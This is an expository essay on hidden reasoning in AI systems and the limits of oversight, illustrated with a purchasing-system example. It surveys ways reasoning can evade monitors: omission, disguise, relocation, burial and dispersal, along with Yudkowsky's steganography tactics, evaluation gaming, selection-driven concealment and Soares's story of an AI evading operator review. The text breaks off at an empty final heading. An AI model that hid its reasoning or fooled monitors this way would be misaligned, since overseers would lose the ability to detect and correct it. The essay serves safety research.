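# Hidden reasoning under oversight, and whether computational cost limits it

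## What an overseer can see of a reasoning process

In AI safety, hidden reasoning is computation that affects what an AI system does and that the people responsible for the system would want to know about, but nothing they read about the system reveals it. This is a concern because developers cannot yet guarantee that an advanced AI system will behave as they intend, so they check on it, and they can only use the evidence they have.

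The overseer is the person, team or system that judges a process and can correct or stop it. The examined process is the model or computation whose behaviour and reasoning the overseer checks. A report is anything the overseer reads about that process, and an inspection tool is whatever produces the report. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can tell, from such evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

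An overseer can observe a reasoning process's actions, the text it produces as it works, or its internal activity. All three are incomplete records of the reasoning, mostly because of how language models compute and how developers train them.

### How a language model computes, and how training shapes it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list up through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer adds a correction: if $h_l$ is the list after layer $l$, the next layer computes $h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l$, where $f_l$ depends on $h_l$ and on the lists belonging to earlier tokens. The numbers passing through the stack are the model's activations. At the top, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token; a program picks one, appends it to the text,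 and the stack runs again. Later runs can consult the activations of earlier tokens, but never from higher up the stack than they have themselves reached. A finished result therefore gets back to the bottom only as text. This is why models write out their working on long problems, and also why some computation never appears in the writing: everything inside a single run ends in one token. (How much a model can do without writing is a matter of measurement, and the figure has been moving.)

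Developers first train a model to predict text and then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices in the better attempts more probable. In the simplest version, the size of the adjustment is proportional to $R - b$, where $R$ is the attempt's score and $b$ is the average score. Nobody specifies the reasoning, and the algorithm strengthens honest and dishonest reasoning equally if they earn the same score. It has no information about anything the grader missed.

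### A purchasing system and its three kinds of report

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI system for its purchasing. The system reads requests from the factories, invites and compares bids, and awards contracts. Its developer trained it by reinforcement learning on a score that combines low prices with punctual delivery. One bidder, Supplier X, is cheap and punctual because it skips safety testing and forges its certificates. The overseer, a small team at the manufacturer, has seen the certificates, which look fine, and would drop Supplier X at once if it knew the truth. The system has detected the forgery from a pattern across thousands of delivery records. Each contract for Supplier X still raises the score used in training, and in that sense the system gains by choosing Supplier X. This incentive can arise without malice because the score leaves out something the overseer cares about.

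The oldest kind of report is the system's **behaviour**, which includes its contracts, its emails to bidders and its answers to questions. The overseer can read all of these but cannot tell from them why the system acted. A contract for the cheapest punctual bidder looks the same whether or not the system has noticed the forgery. Asking the system for its reasons is of limited help, because training has shaped its answers too. In a summary of a May 2026 study by the institute, Jordan Taylor describes monitoring actions alone as a floor for oversight, which works where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Awarding a contract to a low bidder is not incriminating in the way that deleting the audit log would be, and any pattern may show only across hundreds of awards.

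An overseer can also observe behaviour only in situations that have come up. The overseer can stage a test, such as a bidding round with a planted fraud, but the result means little if the system recognises the test and acts differently because of it. Taylor reports that this already threatens the validity of some audits.

**Written reasoning**, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces before it answers. Here the overseer might read that Supplier X has the best price, that its last nine deliveries came early, and that the contract should go to it. If the text also contained the sentence "the certificates are forged, but the score does not depend on that", the overseer would need no other evidence. It is reasonable to hope that models will often write such sentences. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) argued that systems which think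 in human language give overseers an unusual chance to look for the intent to misbehave, but warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the chance may be fragile.

An exercise inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives some idea of how much an overseer gains by reading the reasoning text. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent weeks there playing a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models. This inference from a human to a model holds only if the model has to plan in writing, as the researcher did, and the overseer reads what it writes.

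The purchasing system's text could be accurate in every line and still leave out the forgery. The same stack of layers produces both the text and the decision, so nothing in how a language model works forces the text to mention every consideration that influenced the decision.

**Readings of internal activity** are meant to reveal what a model's text may leave out. The simplest tool for this is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from a model's activations. To build one for the purchasing system, an engineer collects cases with suppliers known to be fraudulent or known to be sound, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations $h$ at some layer. The engineer then fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is near 1 for the fraudulent suppliers and near 0 for the sound ones, where $\sigma$ is a function that converts any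 number to one between 0 and 1. For a new bid, the probe gives a probability of fraud, whatever the model writes.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, because it learns from examples that people have labelled. If all the known frauds involved fake invoices, the probe may have learned to recognise fake invoices rather than fraud in general. A probe can also correctly detect information in the activations but mislead the overseer about how the model uses it. A high reading for Supplier X would mean that something in the activations resembles past cases of fraud, which is a good reason to send an inspector but does not yet explain the contract.

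UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides the evidence differently, listing the messages that AI systems send one another as a separate surface for oversight. For the purchasing system, those messages would be emails to a supplier's AI agent, and an overseer would read them much as it reads the rest of the system's behaviour.

### The problem as Arbital stated it

The gaps described so far are accidents of how models work, but a system trying to deceive its overseer would have a reason to widen them. *Cognitive steganography*, a two-paragraph entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online encyclopedia Arbital, is probably the first clear statement of this problem. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an onlooker does not suspect there is a message. Yudkowsky applied the idea to the thoughts of an artificial general intelligence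 that already wants to deceive its programmers, perhaps because its goals are wrong and it does not want them to notice and edit those goals. Such a system would not want the programmers' monitoring tools, whatever they are, to show its plans.

He listed four things it might try:

- It could have the calculations happen somewhere else, or in an odd mode that the tools cannot read.
- It could make the thoughts look as if they were about something else.
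- It could bury the warning signs under more false alarms than the programmers can check by hand.
- It could make the visible part of its thinking look innocuous.

Flooding the overseer with false alarms differs from the rest because the inspection tool works perfectly well, but the people reading its output run out of time. Thoughts that look innocuous are perhaps the most troubling case. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who are pleased to see that the system is working out what behaviour they want. An obedient system and a deceptive one would both do this, so even a perfectly accurate reading of that one thought cannot distinguish them. In the purchasing case, a probe might correctly show that the system is modelling what its overseer looks for in a supplier, and the overseer would still not know whether to be reassured.

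One of the entry's two replies rests on timing. A system has to form the intention to hide its thoughts before it has hidden any, so the intention is exposed for a while. Yudkowsky concluded that the most critical monitoring tool may be the one that looks for a forming intention to defeat the monitoring. He qualified the premise with "hopefully", and the argument depends heavily on it. The premise assumes that concealment begins as a plan, but reinforcement learning could in principle produce concealment without one. If attempts with bland notes score better than attempts with candid ones, the algorithm makes bland notes more probable, and no intention forms for a monitor to detect. Building a probe for this intention also requires examples of it, and genuine ones may be scarce before the first serious case.

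His other reply is that if the AI's state is perfectly reproducible, the programmers can return to it months later with better tools and look for the intention they missed. This suits language models fairly well because their computation is arithmetic. An overseer who has kept the model, its inputs and the random choices made along the way can rerun it and recover very nearly the same activations. A system that expects such a review must hide from tools that nobody has built yet, which is harder than hiding from present ones. But a later review cannot undo earlier harm. The manufacturer can cancel its contract with Supplier X after six months, but a faulty part may already have injured someone. The approach also depends on record-keeping, and Taylor's summary recommends that developers keep logs sufficient to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. It also warns of future systems that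 keep changing their own weights (the numbers that training sets) between sessions, or store memories in a form less readable than text. Either change would make past reasoning harder to reconstruct.

### Oversight in 2026

Thought-monitoring, which was hypothetical when Yudkowsky wrote, is now routine. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI reviews another's actions and reasoning text. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers run inside their own companies. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, then an investigating agent and further automated investigation, and finally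 a human response.

*Loss of Oversight*, the May 2026 study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, is the broadest assessment of how well these techniques work. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-governmental organisations. They found that existing techniques largely work on today's systems because the models happen to reason in readable text, have limited ability to game evaluations, and have internal representations that roughly correspond to human concepts. They identify more than twenty distinct ways in which such properties could erode, and judge that newer methods are not mature enough to compensate. They rate chain of thought as the most informative signal currently available, but one under significant pressure. Simple probes are used in some production systems, while more advanced methods of reading internal activity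 remain experimental.

In a personal assessment separate from the institute's, Taylor called oversight "not great, not terrible". Overseers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad. When researchers build a model with a hidden goal that it can recognise, other researchers can usually find the goal. Models that are unaware of their own flaw are much harder to catch. The experts disagreed on many other points, including whether developers will move to architectures that reason entirely in internal states, which would eliminate the most informative kind of report.

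Seven months later, the institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of these properties were weakening in its pre-release tests of models, some faster than the researchers had expected. In the weakest of the institute's simulated sandboxes, the monitor read actions but not reasoning. There, 45 percent of the escapes that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, and the test version had its safeguards switched off, so the figure measures what the model could do and is weak evidence of how often it would do it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects written reasoning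 to become a poorer guide as models grow more intelligent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries in detail to assess how much assurance this gives in one company's case. Its argument about misalignment (an AI acting on aims its developers did not intend) starts from the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the previous rating was "very low".

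Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and described their effort as relatively lightweight. They also gave the company a right of veto and redaction, though Anthropic removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Because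 their agreement rests mainly on what the models cannot yet do, it holds only until models can do it, and it gives no reason to think that the company's reports would show the change.

The extra computation that hiding seems to require might give an overseer more durable assurance. The purchasing system would have to choose Supplier X for one set of reasons and also produce a consistent account, in its actions, its text and its activations, that leaves those reasons out. If the open version of a computation takes $C$ operations and the hidden version takes $kC$, the factor $k$ measures the overhead. A $k$ of a million would put concealment out of reach of any real system, whereas a $k$ of 1.01 would protect nobody. Even a large overhead helps only if something limits or penalises the extra computation, such as a deadline, a cap on computing power, or a training process that favours computations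 with fewer operations. Two questions remain. Can reasoning that an overseer would want to know about stay out of every report while the overseer is examining the process? If it can in principle, does the extra computation required prevent it in practice?

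## Ways reasoning can escape a report

Computation counts as hidden reasoning if it affects what the process does, the overseer would want to know about it, and no report reveals it. The purchasing system's knowledge of the forged certificates is an easy case, but most cases are harder. The definition doesn't cover everything a model leaves unsaid, because that would make every computation suspect.

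A computation affects what the process does if removing only that computation would make the process act differently in some situation it might face, even one that hasn't come up yet. For example, a rule for handling audits is part of how the purchasing system works even in a year without an audit.

The overseer would want to know about a computation if learning of it would change a judgement or prompt a correction, even if the overseer had not thought to ask about it. The manufacturer's team does not need to know how the system converts zlotys into euros, but it would drop Supplier X if it knew about the forgery. UK AISI gives monitoring a similar scope, which covers mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

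The word "reveals" is the strictest part of the definition. A report can contain information that the overseer lacks the time or skill to extract.

### Hard cases

Every explanation is incomplete. The purchasing system performs an enormous number of multiplications for a single contract, and no note could list them all. The team loses nothing if the notes omit how the system rounded delivery times, but omitting the forgery hides reasoning that matters, even if every line is true and nothing in the system was aiming at concealment.

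Some reports are too technical for their readers. Suppose the notes come with a forty-page statistical appendix, and a table on page 31 shows a pattern of defects that real safety tests would have made almost impossible. A forensic statistician would see the problem at once, but the purchasing team would miss it. By the definition, the reasoning is hidden from the team but not from the statistician, because hiddenness is a relation between a computation and a particular overseer. Someone could fairly object that the information was there all along. That is a reason for the team to hire the statistician, but until it does, it will keep paying Supplier X.

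A habit can meet the definition even if no one intended it. The system might favour bidders who write long emails because the large, reliable firms in its training data happened to do so. The habit determines who wins contracts, and the team would want to correct it, but it never appears in the notes. Habits like this are a large part of the practical problem. Taylor and colleagues count isolated backdoors (changes to a model that alter its behaviour only when a secret trigger appears) among the hard-to-catch flaws that a model is unaware of.

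A model may also behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it, which Taylor and colleagues call evaluation gaming. The purchasing system might reject forged certificates in a bidding round that it recognises as staged and accept them in a real one. Its behaviour in the test would then mislead the team, but its reasoning is hidden only if the other reports fail too. If the system writes "this round looks staged" in its notes, a team that reads them can discount the result. If neither the notes nor a probe shows that the system recognised the test, the team is worse off than if it had never run the test, because it now has evidence for a false conclusion.

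### Five forms

Reasoning can fail to reach the overseer through omission, disguise, relocation, burial or dispersal. The forms overlap, but they defeat different tools.

The simplest way for reasoning to escape a report is omission, as when the notes cover price and punctuality but never mention the certificates. This can happen without any instruction to conceal. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), a model that researchers had modified for study apparently completed side tasks without mentioning them in its written reasoning, although nobody had told it to hide them. Rereading the notes will not expose an omission, so the team has to test for one by changing the inputs. If deleting the suspicious delivery records changes the awards, the records mattered. Interventions like this are one of the three kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*,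 which concludes that frontier models are generally but not perfectly monitorable.

Disguised reasoning appears in the report but reads as if it concerned something else. The notes might praise Supplier X's "administrative efficiency" when the real reason for the decision was how little testing it does. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) covers research suggesting that monitors can miss misconduct when little besides the written reasoning would reveal it. In such cases the actions look normal, so nothing else in the record contradicts the innocent reading.

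In relocation, the computation happens where no tool is monitoring it. The system might choose Supplier X within its layers before it writes the first line of its notes. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls this kind of computation invisible reasoning, and cites evidence that researchers can sometimes read a model's final answer from its activations long before a monitor could find it in the text. The computation can also happen outside the model. If a supplier's AI agent compares the bids and returns a ranking, a probe inside the purchasing system won't detect the comparison. An overseer can respond by putting tools in more places, which is expensive but familiar work.

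Reasoning can be buried even in a complete report. If the system produces nine hundred pages of notes for each contract, the forgery may be on page 612 in plain words. It is possible to calculate how many pages or alarms an overseer has the resources to check, but burial already rules out requiring the system to write down everything as a remedy.

Dispersal spreads the reasoning over steps that are each harmless. One routine in the purchasing system estimates how long each award will take to clear. Another finds that awards take longest when someone questions the certificates. A third ranks bids higher if they will clear quickly. Certificates from real safety tests record failed parts and repeated measurements, which attract questions. Forged certificates have no such flaws, so the three routines together steer contracts towards forgers, although an engineer who reviewed each routine separately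 would approve it.

Yudkowsky's list of what a deceptive system might try includes nothing quite like dispersal. He assumed that there was a thought to hide. When reasoning is dispersed, there may be no such thought in any one place, and reading each step more closely does not help.

### Intent and selection

Concealment by intent happens when a system represents that an overseer is checking it and chooses an action because it will keep the overseer ignorant. Concealment by selection can happen without such intent, as long as a process such as training keeps the versions whose reports look good and discards the rest.

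An experiment with simulated organisms shows that selection can produce evasion without intent. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his organisms replicated. He had the simulation pause after every mutation, measure the mutant in an isolated test environment, and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually organisms evolved that stopped replicating in the test environment and resumed outside it. Ofria made the test environment harder to recognise, and organisms then evolved that sped up at random, so some passed the test. The deletions favoured these behaviours by removing the lineages that did not evade the test.

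The same process can work quickly on written reasoning. Suppose 1 percent of the purchasing system's notes are bland, meaning they skip awkward facts, and the other 99 percent are candid. The developer keeps retraining the system on runs that passed review. Bland notes always pass, while candid ones raise questions and pass half the time. If each retraining reproduces the mix that passed, the ratio of bland notes to candid ones doubles every round, reaching $2^n/99$ after $n$ rounds. After seven rounds 56 percent of the notes are bland, and after ten rounds 91 percent. These numbers are invented, and we would need experiments to learn how far real training has this effect. But nobody in the example, including the system, decided to conceal anything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes the related point that the reasoning a prompt draws from an ordinary language model is under the same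 selection pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes.

Researchers who define deception disagree about whether it requires intent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition by Ward and colleagues, in which $S$ deceives $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if:

- $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision or action;
- $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
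- $S$ does not believe that $\phi$ is true.

*AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects rather than by intention. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour, and strategic silence can count as a signal. This makes deception measurable without a theory of what the system intends, though the paper accepts that intention still matters when a system has openly adversarial goals.

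Hidden reasoning differs from deception under either definition. The team believed Supplier X's certificates were genuine as soon as it saw them, so the forger caused the belief and the purchasing system only left it uncorrected. Whether the system deceived the team depends on how far silence counts as a cause, but its reasoning was hidden in any case. Conversely, a system that writes "I will bluff this bidder about the rival's price" in notes that its overseer reads may be deceiving the bidder, but it is hiding nothing from the overseer.

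What agents write about their own choices may not settle what they intended. *Evolving Deception* (2026) uses such reflections to classify the intent behind each bid made by AI agents that compete by bidding and revise their strategies over time. When the revision process encouraged deception, the agent built on the model Kimi mostly stopped choosing whether to deceive and worked on improving its falsehoods, an intent that reached a frequency of 0.9. When the process encouraged honesty, the intent to stop deceiving reached a frequency of 0.9 in the agent built on Qwen but only 0.6 in the Kimi agent, which still chose deception at a frequency of 0.3. The paper judges that the deception was a deliberate strategy rather than an error, even when the process encouraged neither honesty nor deception.

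An agent's reflections are decent evidence of intent when the agent states its intent in them. But a reflection is also a report, and it can leave things out. An agent that selection has shaped to omit things has no intention to record, and an agent that plans to conceal something might leave the plan out of its reflections. Reflections are therefore much better evidence that intent was present than that it was absent.

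Selection has a similar effect among people. A tobacco company is unlikely to promote a manager who finds its products indefensible, so its chief executive may sincerely believe in them. In that case, an interviewer would find no lie, and would learn more from how the company chooses whom to promote. Similarly, an overseer worried about selection should look at what training rewarded.

### The story in "Deep Deceptiveness"

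A system could also arrive at deception through ordinary problem-solving, even after being trained not to deceive. The best-known account of how this could happen is Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), an essay told mostly as a story. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, was replying to researchers who hoped that developers could simply train AI not to be deceptive.

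An early artificial general intelligence is helping to build something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell by sending instructions to a biology laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it not to produce deceptive outputs. The training has also produced an internal censor, a set of mechanisms that detect the beginnings of a deceptive thought and shut it down. The system thinks in parallel threads.

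One thread is assembling a batch of experiments, and the instructions have become very long. A side thread checks what could go wrong by drastically simplifying the plan and looking for flaws in the simple version, a technique that training has recently rewarded. On a deeper pass, it finds that whenever instructions have been longer than ever before, the laboratory has been disproportionately slow to start. It extrapolates a more than 1 percent chance that this batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

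The delays actually happen because the operators read unusually long instructions and sometimes reject them. The estimate is so inaccurate because the developers kept the rejected batches out of the system's training and memory, as older work on safe interruption had suggested. The system therefore has no record of a harmless rejection.

The censor stops the AI from thinking about how to avoid the operators' review, but the AI can still think about how to avoid a delay. In one thread, it tries to shorten the instructions, without success. In another, it compares old instructions with their delays and finds that the delays depend on a certain kind of novelty as well as length, and that they vary with the style of the questions operators asked that day. The next thoughts would be about the operators, so the thread stalls.

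A monitoring thread, which exists to get stalled work moving, treats this as a routine fault and reschedules the work, which stalls again. Applying a technique that has worked elsewhere, the thread then translates the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted links with a goal state. Here, some points represent operators, and the weights represent how carefully each operator tends to check. A brute-force search finds a schedule of requests that will get the long batch through. The censor does not react because it has never operated on networks of this kind. Extending it to them might damage the system's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

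In the story's sequel, the monitoring thread translates the solution back into the original terms to find out what had gone wrong. Every thought translates cleanly, so a gap in knowledge can't explain the stalling. This prompts the system to examine itself, and it finds that its thinking does not run normally on some subjects.

Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely, and expects real systems to be stranger and harder to read. He offers it as one instance of an argument that does not depend on the details:

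1. Deceiving the overseer would in fact advance the system's aims. This is a fact about the system's situation, and it holds whatever the system happens to be thinking.
2. General reasoning is good at finding and using facts that advance an aim, partly because it combines techniques in ways that never came up in training.
3. Training against deceptive thoughts makes the system avoid the kinds of thought that the training could recognise, but does not change the fact.
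4. Training against the combination of techniques would cripple the general ability that the developers wanted.

If this is right, a more capable system has more routes to the same result, and good conduct in an early system is poor evidence about how a more capable one will behave. Soares compares this with human scruples. Most people would refuse to stab a hundred civilians, but that is weak evidence about whether they would drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands. He sees two ways to avoid the problem: developers could build a system whose aims deception really would not serve, or they could make sure that its techniques never combine to produce deception. The second would take a much deeper understanding of the system's thinking than he believed the optimists were counting on.

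### Whether training could instil an endorsed aversion to deceiving

The claim about the system's aims drew the most substantial reply. A commenter on the essay objected that the system in the example was bound to fail because it applies its intelligence to one explicit desire, solving the nanotechnology problem, and has no comparable desire to be honest or helpful. The commenter argued that a system with both desires, each strong and endorsed on reflection, would put the same ingenuity into honesty. It would search its own plans for anything resembling deception and be glad to catch it early. Deceiving the overseer would no longer advance its aims taken together, so the argument would fail at its first claim. Soares himself lists this as the first way out, so the dispute is about whether training could produce such a system.

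The commenter suggested that penalties for deception might affect an AI the way a hot stove affects a person. Someone who touches a hot stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it. Because wanting to touch the stove so often leads to touching it, the person comes to dislike the wanting too, and so wants not to have that desire.

A sceptic replied that touching a stove is a single recognisable event, whereas deception takes many forms. Training would penalise only the crude signs of deception that developers had managed to specify, so the system would learn reflexes against those signs. If it later reflected on these reflexes, it would notice that they interfered with its other aims, and would be more likely to work around them than to adopt them as values.

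The first commenter saw no reason why honesty should give way to nanotechnology, since each aim makes the other harder. An agent can care about both and remain stable. Let $A$ be the effort it puts into nanotechnology and $B$ the effort it puts into honesty, with $A + B = 1$, and suppose it maximises $\log A + \log B$. The best split is $A = B = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The agent never abandons either aim, because the logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero.

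This proves that such a balance is possible, but the result depends on the formula. If the agent instead maximises $A + cB$ with $c$ below 1, it puts everything into nanotechnology and nothing into honesty. Even the balanced agent will trade away a little honesty for a proportionally larger gain elsewhere. An overseer would want to know which kind of agent training had produced, but the example cannot show this.

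The sceptic also argued that honesty is harder to train into an AI than a concrete goal such as inventing nanotechnology, because avoiding deception means avoiding a vast and irregular category of acts. A set of $n$ things has $2^n$ subsets, each a possible category, so 300 things give more categories than there are atoms in the observable universe. Labelling all 300 would settle which category was meant, but an AI can act in far too many ways for anyone to label them all. The sceptic concluded that any feasible amount of training data can teach only the few categories a learner is already inclined to learn. Another commenter objected that the same reasoning would rule out learning to write poetry, which models learned even though nobody can define it. The sceptic replied that models learned poetry as a by-product of predicting text, and that a slightly wrong idea of deception could be disastrous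 in edge cases, unlike a slightly wrong idea of poetry, which is harmless.

The poetry example refutes the simplest form of the counting argument. The point about the edges still stands, as does one that Soares made in a different exchange, that getting a system to care about reporting its own workings is harder than getting it to understand them. A model may classify deception very well and still not act on that classification.

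The defender of endorsed honesty conceded that the penalty scheme was a bad plan, that they knew of no procedure that would reliably produce a chosen second-order desire, and that a penalty for deceiving is by default also a penalty for getting caught. The last concession is serious because the training data then fits learning to hide deception as well as it fits learning not to deceive. Another participant added that a system needs coherence, general ability and an understanding of its own situation before it can hold lasting endorsed values, and that these same properties make it dangerous if its values are wrong. The reply was that a system too immature for endorsed values is also easier to contain, and that cruder habits might be enough in the meantime.

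Nobody in the exchange showed that an endorsed aversion is impossible, or how to produce one. Soares's argument is therefore conditional, but still useful. If training changes only which thoughts a system avoids, deception remains useful to the system. Training has to change the system's aims, and an overseer cannot infer that it has from an absence of deceptive-looking thoughts.

### Whether the censor must be so easy to escape

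Other replies objected to the censor itself. One commenter suggested replacing it with an evaluator that would mark down any plan that involved deception, and any plan to get the benefits of deception by other means. Such a system would not be looking for workarounds, but it could still find one by accident, as happens in Soares's story, where no thread sets out to evade anything. To address this, the commenter proposed a more robust evaluator that would translate every plan back into plain terms and consider it from several angles before approving it. This would block the route in the story, but it would add computation to every plan, and it assumes that the evaluator can continue to interpret whatever new formats the system uses.

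Another reply was that deception is a relation between the system and a person, and so is a consequence in the world. A planner that already avoids plans that would flood the laboratory could use the same foresight to avoid plans that would leave the operators ignorant.

This is probably the most promising reply, because it does not depend on what a thought looks like. It also exposes a flaw in the training that Soares describes. An honest planner needs to foresee when the operators would fail to notice a problem with a schedule. To do that, the system has to think about the operators' review, and its censor blocks that thought.

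The consequences of a line of reasoning can be remote, though. Soares gives the extreme case of a system that finds a task too hard, writes a second AI to do it, and does not copy its own censoring mechanisms into that AI. The second AI then deceives people. A detector trained on thoughts about manipulating people would probably not react to the omission, because leaving out the mechanisms is not itself a deceptive act.

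Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who read a draft, asked why the nearest route left open by the censor would be as exotic as a search over networks when something more mundane would do. Soares thought this was a fair question. The answer matters because mundane workarounds would probably show up early, in weak systems and ordinary tests, where developers could study them. Xu also thought the essay criticised the wrong plan. In his view, people who want non-deceptive AI mostly plan to train it to report its internals faithfully, and do not expect penalties on behaviour to be enough. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who did seem to expect such penalties to be enough.

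A commenter in a related discussion accepted the argument in the limit of very capable systems, but said that in practice much depends on how capable the system is, how strongly its environment rewards deception, and how many complicated ways it has to influence the outcome. Explaining why a protein recipe is safe offers far more of these ways than inserting a flaw into code. The purchasing system is somewhere in between, because it has a few well-defined actions but also writes freely to hundreds of people.

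The essay shows that a system could pass every check on its individual thoughts and still act on a plan that its overseer would reject. It contains no experiment and does not establish how often real systems would do so. A later reviewer called the essay a substantial influence but wanted its line of thought developed with less reliance on stories.

### What a tool would have to detect

If no single thought is deceptive, a tool that grades thoughts one at a time will miss the deception, however accurate it is. Grading combinations of thoughts could catch it, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A thousand steps of reasoning contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and the plan in Soares's story took more than three steps.

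A tool could instead follow what the symbols stand for. In the story, a response delay represents the forbidden fact that people are reviewing the instructions, and later a weight in a network represents an operator's carefulness. A probe trained on plain-language examples to recognise thoughts about operators would probably miss both. To catch them, the tool would have to track the meaning through each translation, which would require information on what the system has learned about delays and networks as well as people.

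The stalling is an easier clue to detect. The censor left a trace each time it stopped a thread, and the monitoring thread noted the incident. An overseer who logged these interruptions would have seen the same work stall repeatedly whenever it came near the operators, then succeed in another format. That pattern alone proves nothing, but it is a good reason to examine what the network represents. This method depends on the censor reacting, so it would not help with a system that went straight to the abstract format.

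An overseer can also test what a plan depends on without examining the agent's thoughts. In their December paper, Taylor and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that an overseer can catch it when it does something undesirable, which doesn't require finding a deceptive thought. The laboratory's operators could change who reviews instructions on which days, rerun the system, and see whether its schedule changes. The purchasing team could similarly vary how closely it examines certificates. If Supplier X wins more contracts whenever scrutiny is light, the awards depend on scrutiny, even if the word "scrutiny" never appears in the notes.

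This kind of test is difficult to interpret because well-behaved systems also adapt to their overseers. A considerate system might avoid sending long documents on a Friday because nobody will read them until Monday, and its schedule would change in the test just as the deceptive system's does. To tell the two apart, the overseer has to know whether the change leaves people less informed about something that matters. In the purchasing case, the overseer would have to know that the certificates are forged, which so far only the system has worked out.

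## Knowing everything the examined process knows

An overseer who already knew about the forgery would not need a clever test. This suggests a general standard for oversight, which is that the overseer should know everything the examined process knows. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked for several years to make that standard precise. An overseer can be more intelligent than the process and still fail to meet it.

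### The informed oversight problem

In 2016 Christiano posed the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer trains a less capable agent by scoring its actions. Suppose the task is to write an original essay using a library of a million books, and the agent copies a chapter from one of them. The overseer could write a better essay than the agent, but to detect the copying it would have to find the right book, and only the agent knows which one that is. The copy reads well, so the overseer gives it a high score, and training reinforces plagiarism.

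In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an agent produces an action $y$ with true value $U(y)$ and receives a score $B(y)$, the overseer's estimate of that value. If $B(y)$ accounted for everything the agent knew, the agent could do no better than to pursue $U(y)$. But $B(y)$ leaves out any thoughts the agent has while choosing $y$ that the overseer never has.

One of the entry's examples uses a one-way function $O$, such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute and designed to be infeasible to reverse. The overseer values strings of the form $O(111x)$, where $111x$ is three ones followed by some string $x$. Suppose the agent picks a 100-bit $x$ and computes $y = O(111x)$ in one step. An overseer who sees only $y$ has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ candidates for $x$. Trying them all would take 40,000 years at a billion billion tries per second, so no realistic advantage in computing power makes up for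 not knowing $x$.

Here the agent can reveal $x$, and the overseer can check it in one step. The entry also reverses the example, so that the overseer wants a string that is not $O(111x)$ for any short $x$. An honest agent picks 256 random bits, which will almost never have the forbidden form. A dishonest agent supplies $O(111x)$ and keeps $x$ secret. The overseer cannot tell the two strings apart, and the honest agent has no short proof of its honesty. A commenter on the entry pointed out that in such cases the only short proof is that something is wrong, so the overseer has to find a way to draw out the evidence against an action. The purchasing team has the same problem with Supplier X.

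In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders tried to solve the plagiarism case with larger penalties. If the overseer has time to compare each essay with ten of the million books, it catches a copied chapter about once in 100,000 attempts. Making the penalty 100,000 times as large then gives copying the same penalty, on average, as if the overseer caught it every time. But an agent that learns from experience might copy for a very long time before it was first penalized. For the strings above, an overseer guessing one $x$ per attempt would have to multiply the penalty by $10^{30}$.

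Another remedy is to show the overseer the steps the agent took. A log of the books it opened might expose plagiarism, but an agent that had memorised the chapter during training could copy it from its weights without opening a book. Arbital notes that reading an agent's thoughts requires some understanding of how its mind is built.

The overseer could instead reject anything it does not understand, but the developer would then have a much weaker agent than a less careful competitor. Every action has some consequences that nobody has traced, and some actions work reliably for reasons that are very hard to discover.

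### What a computation can be said to believe

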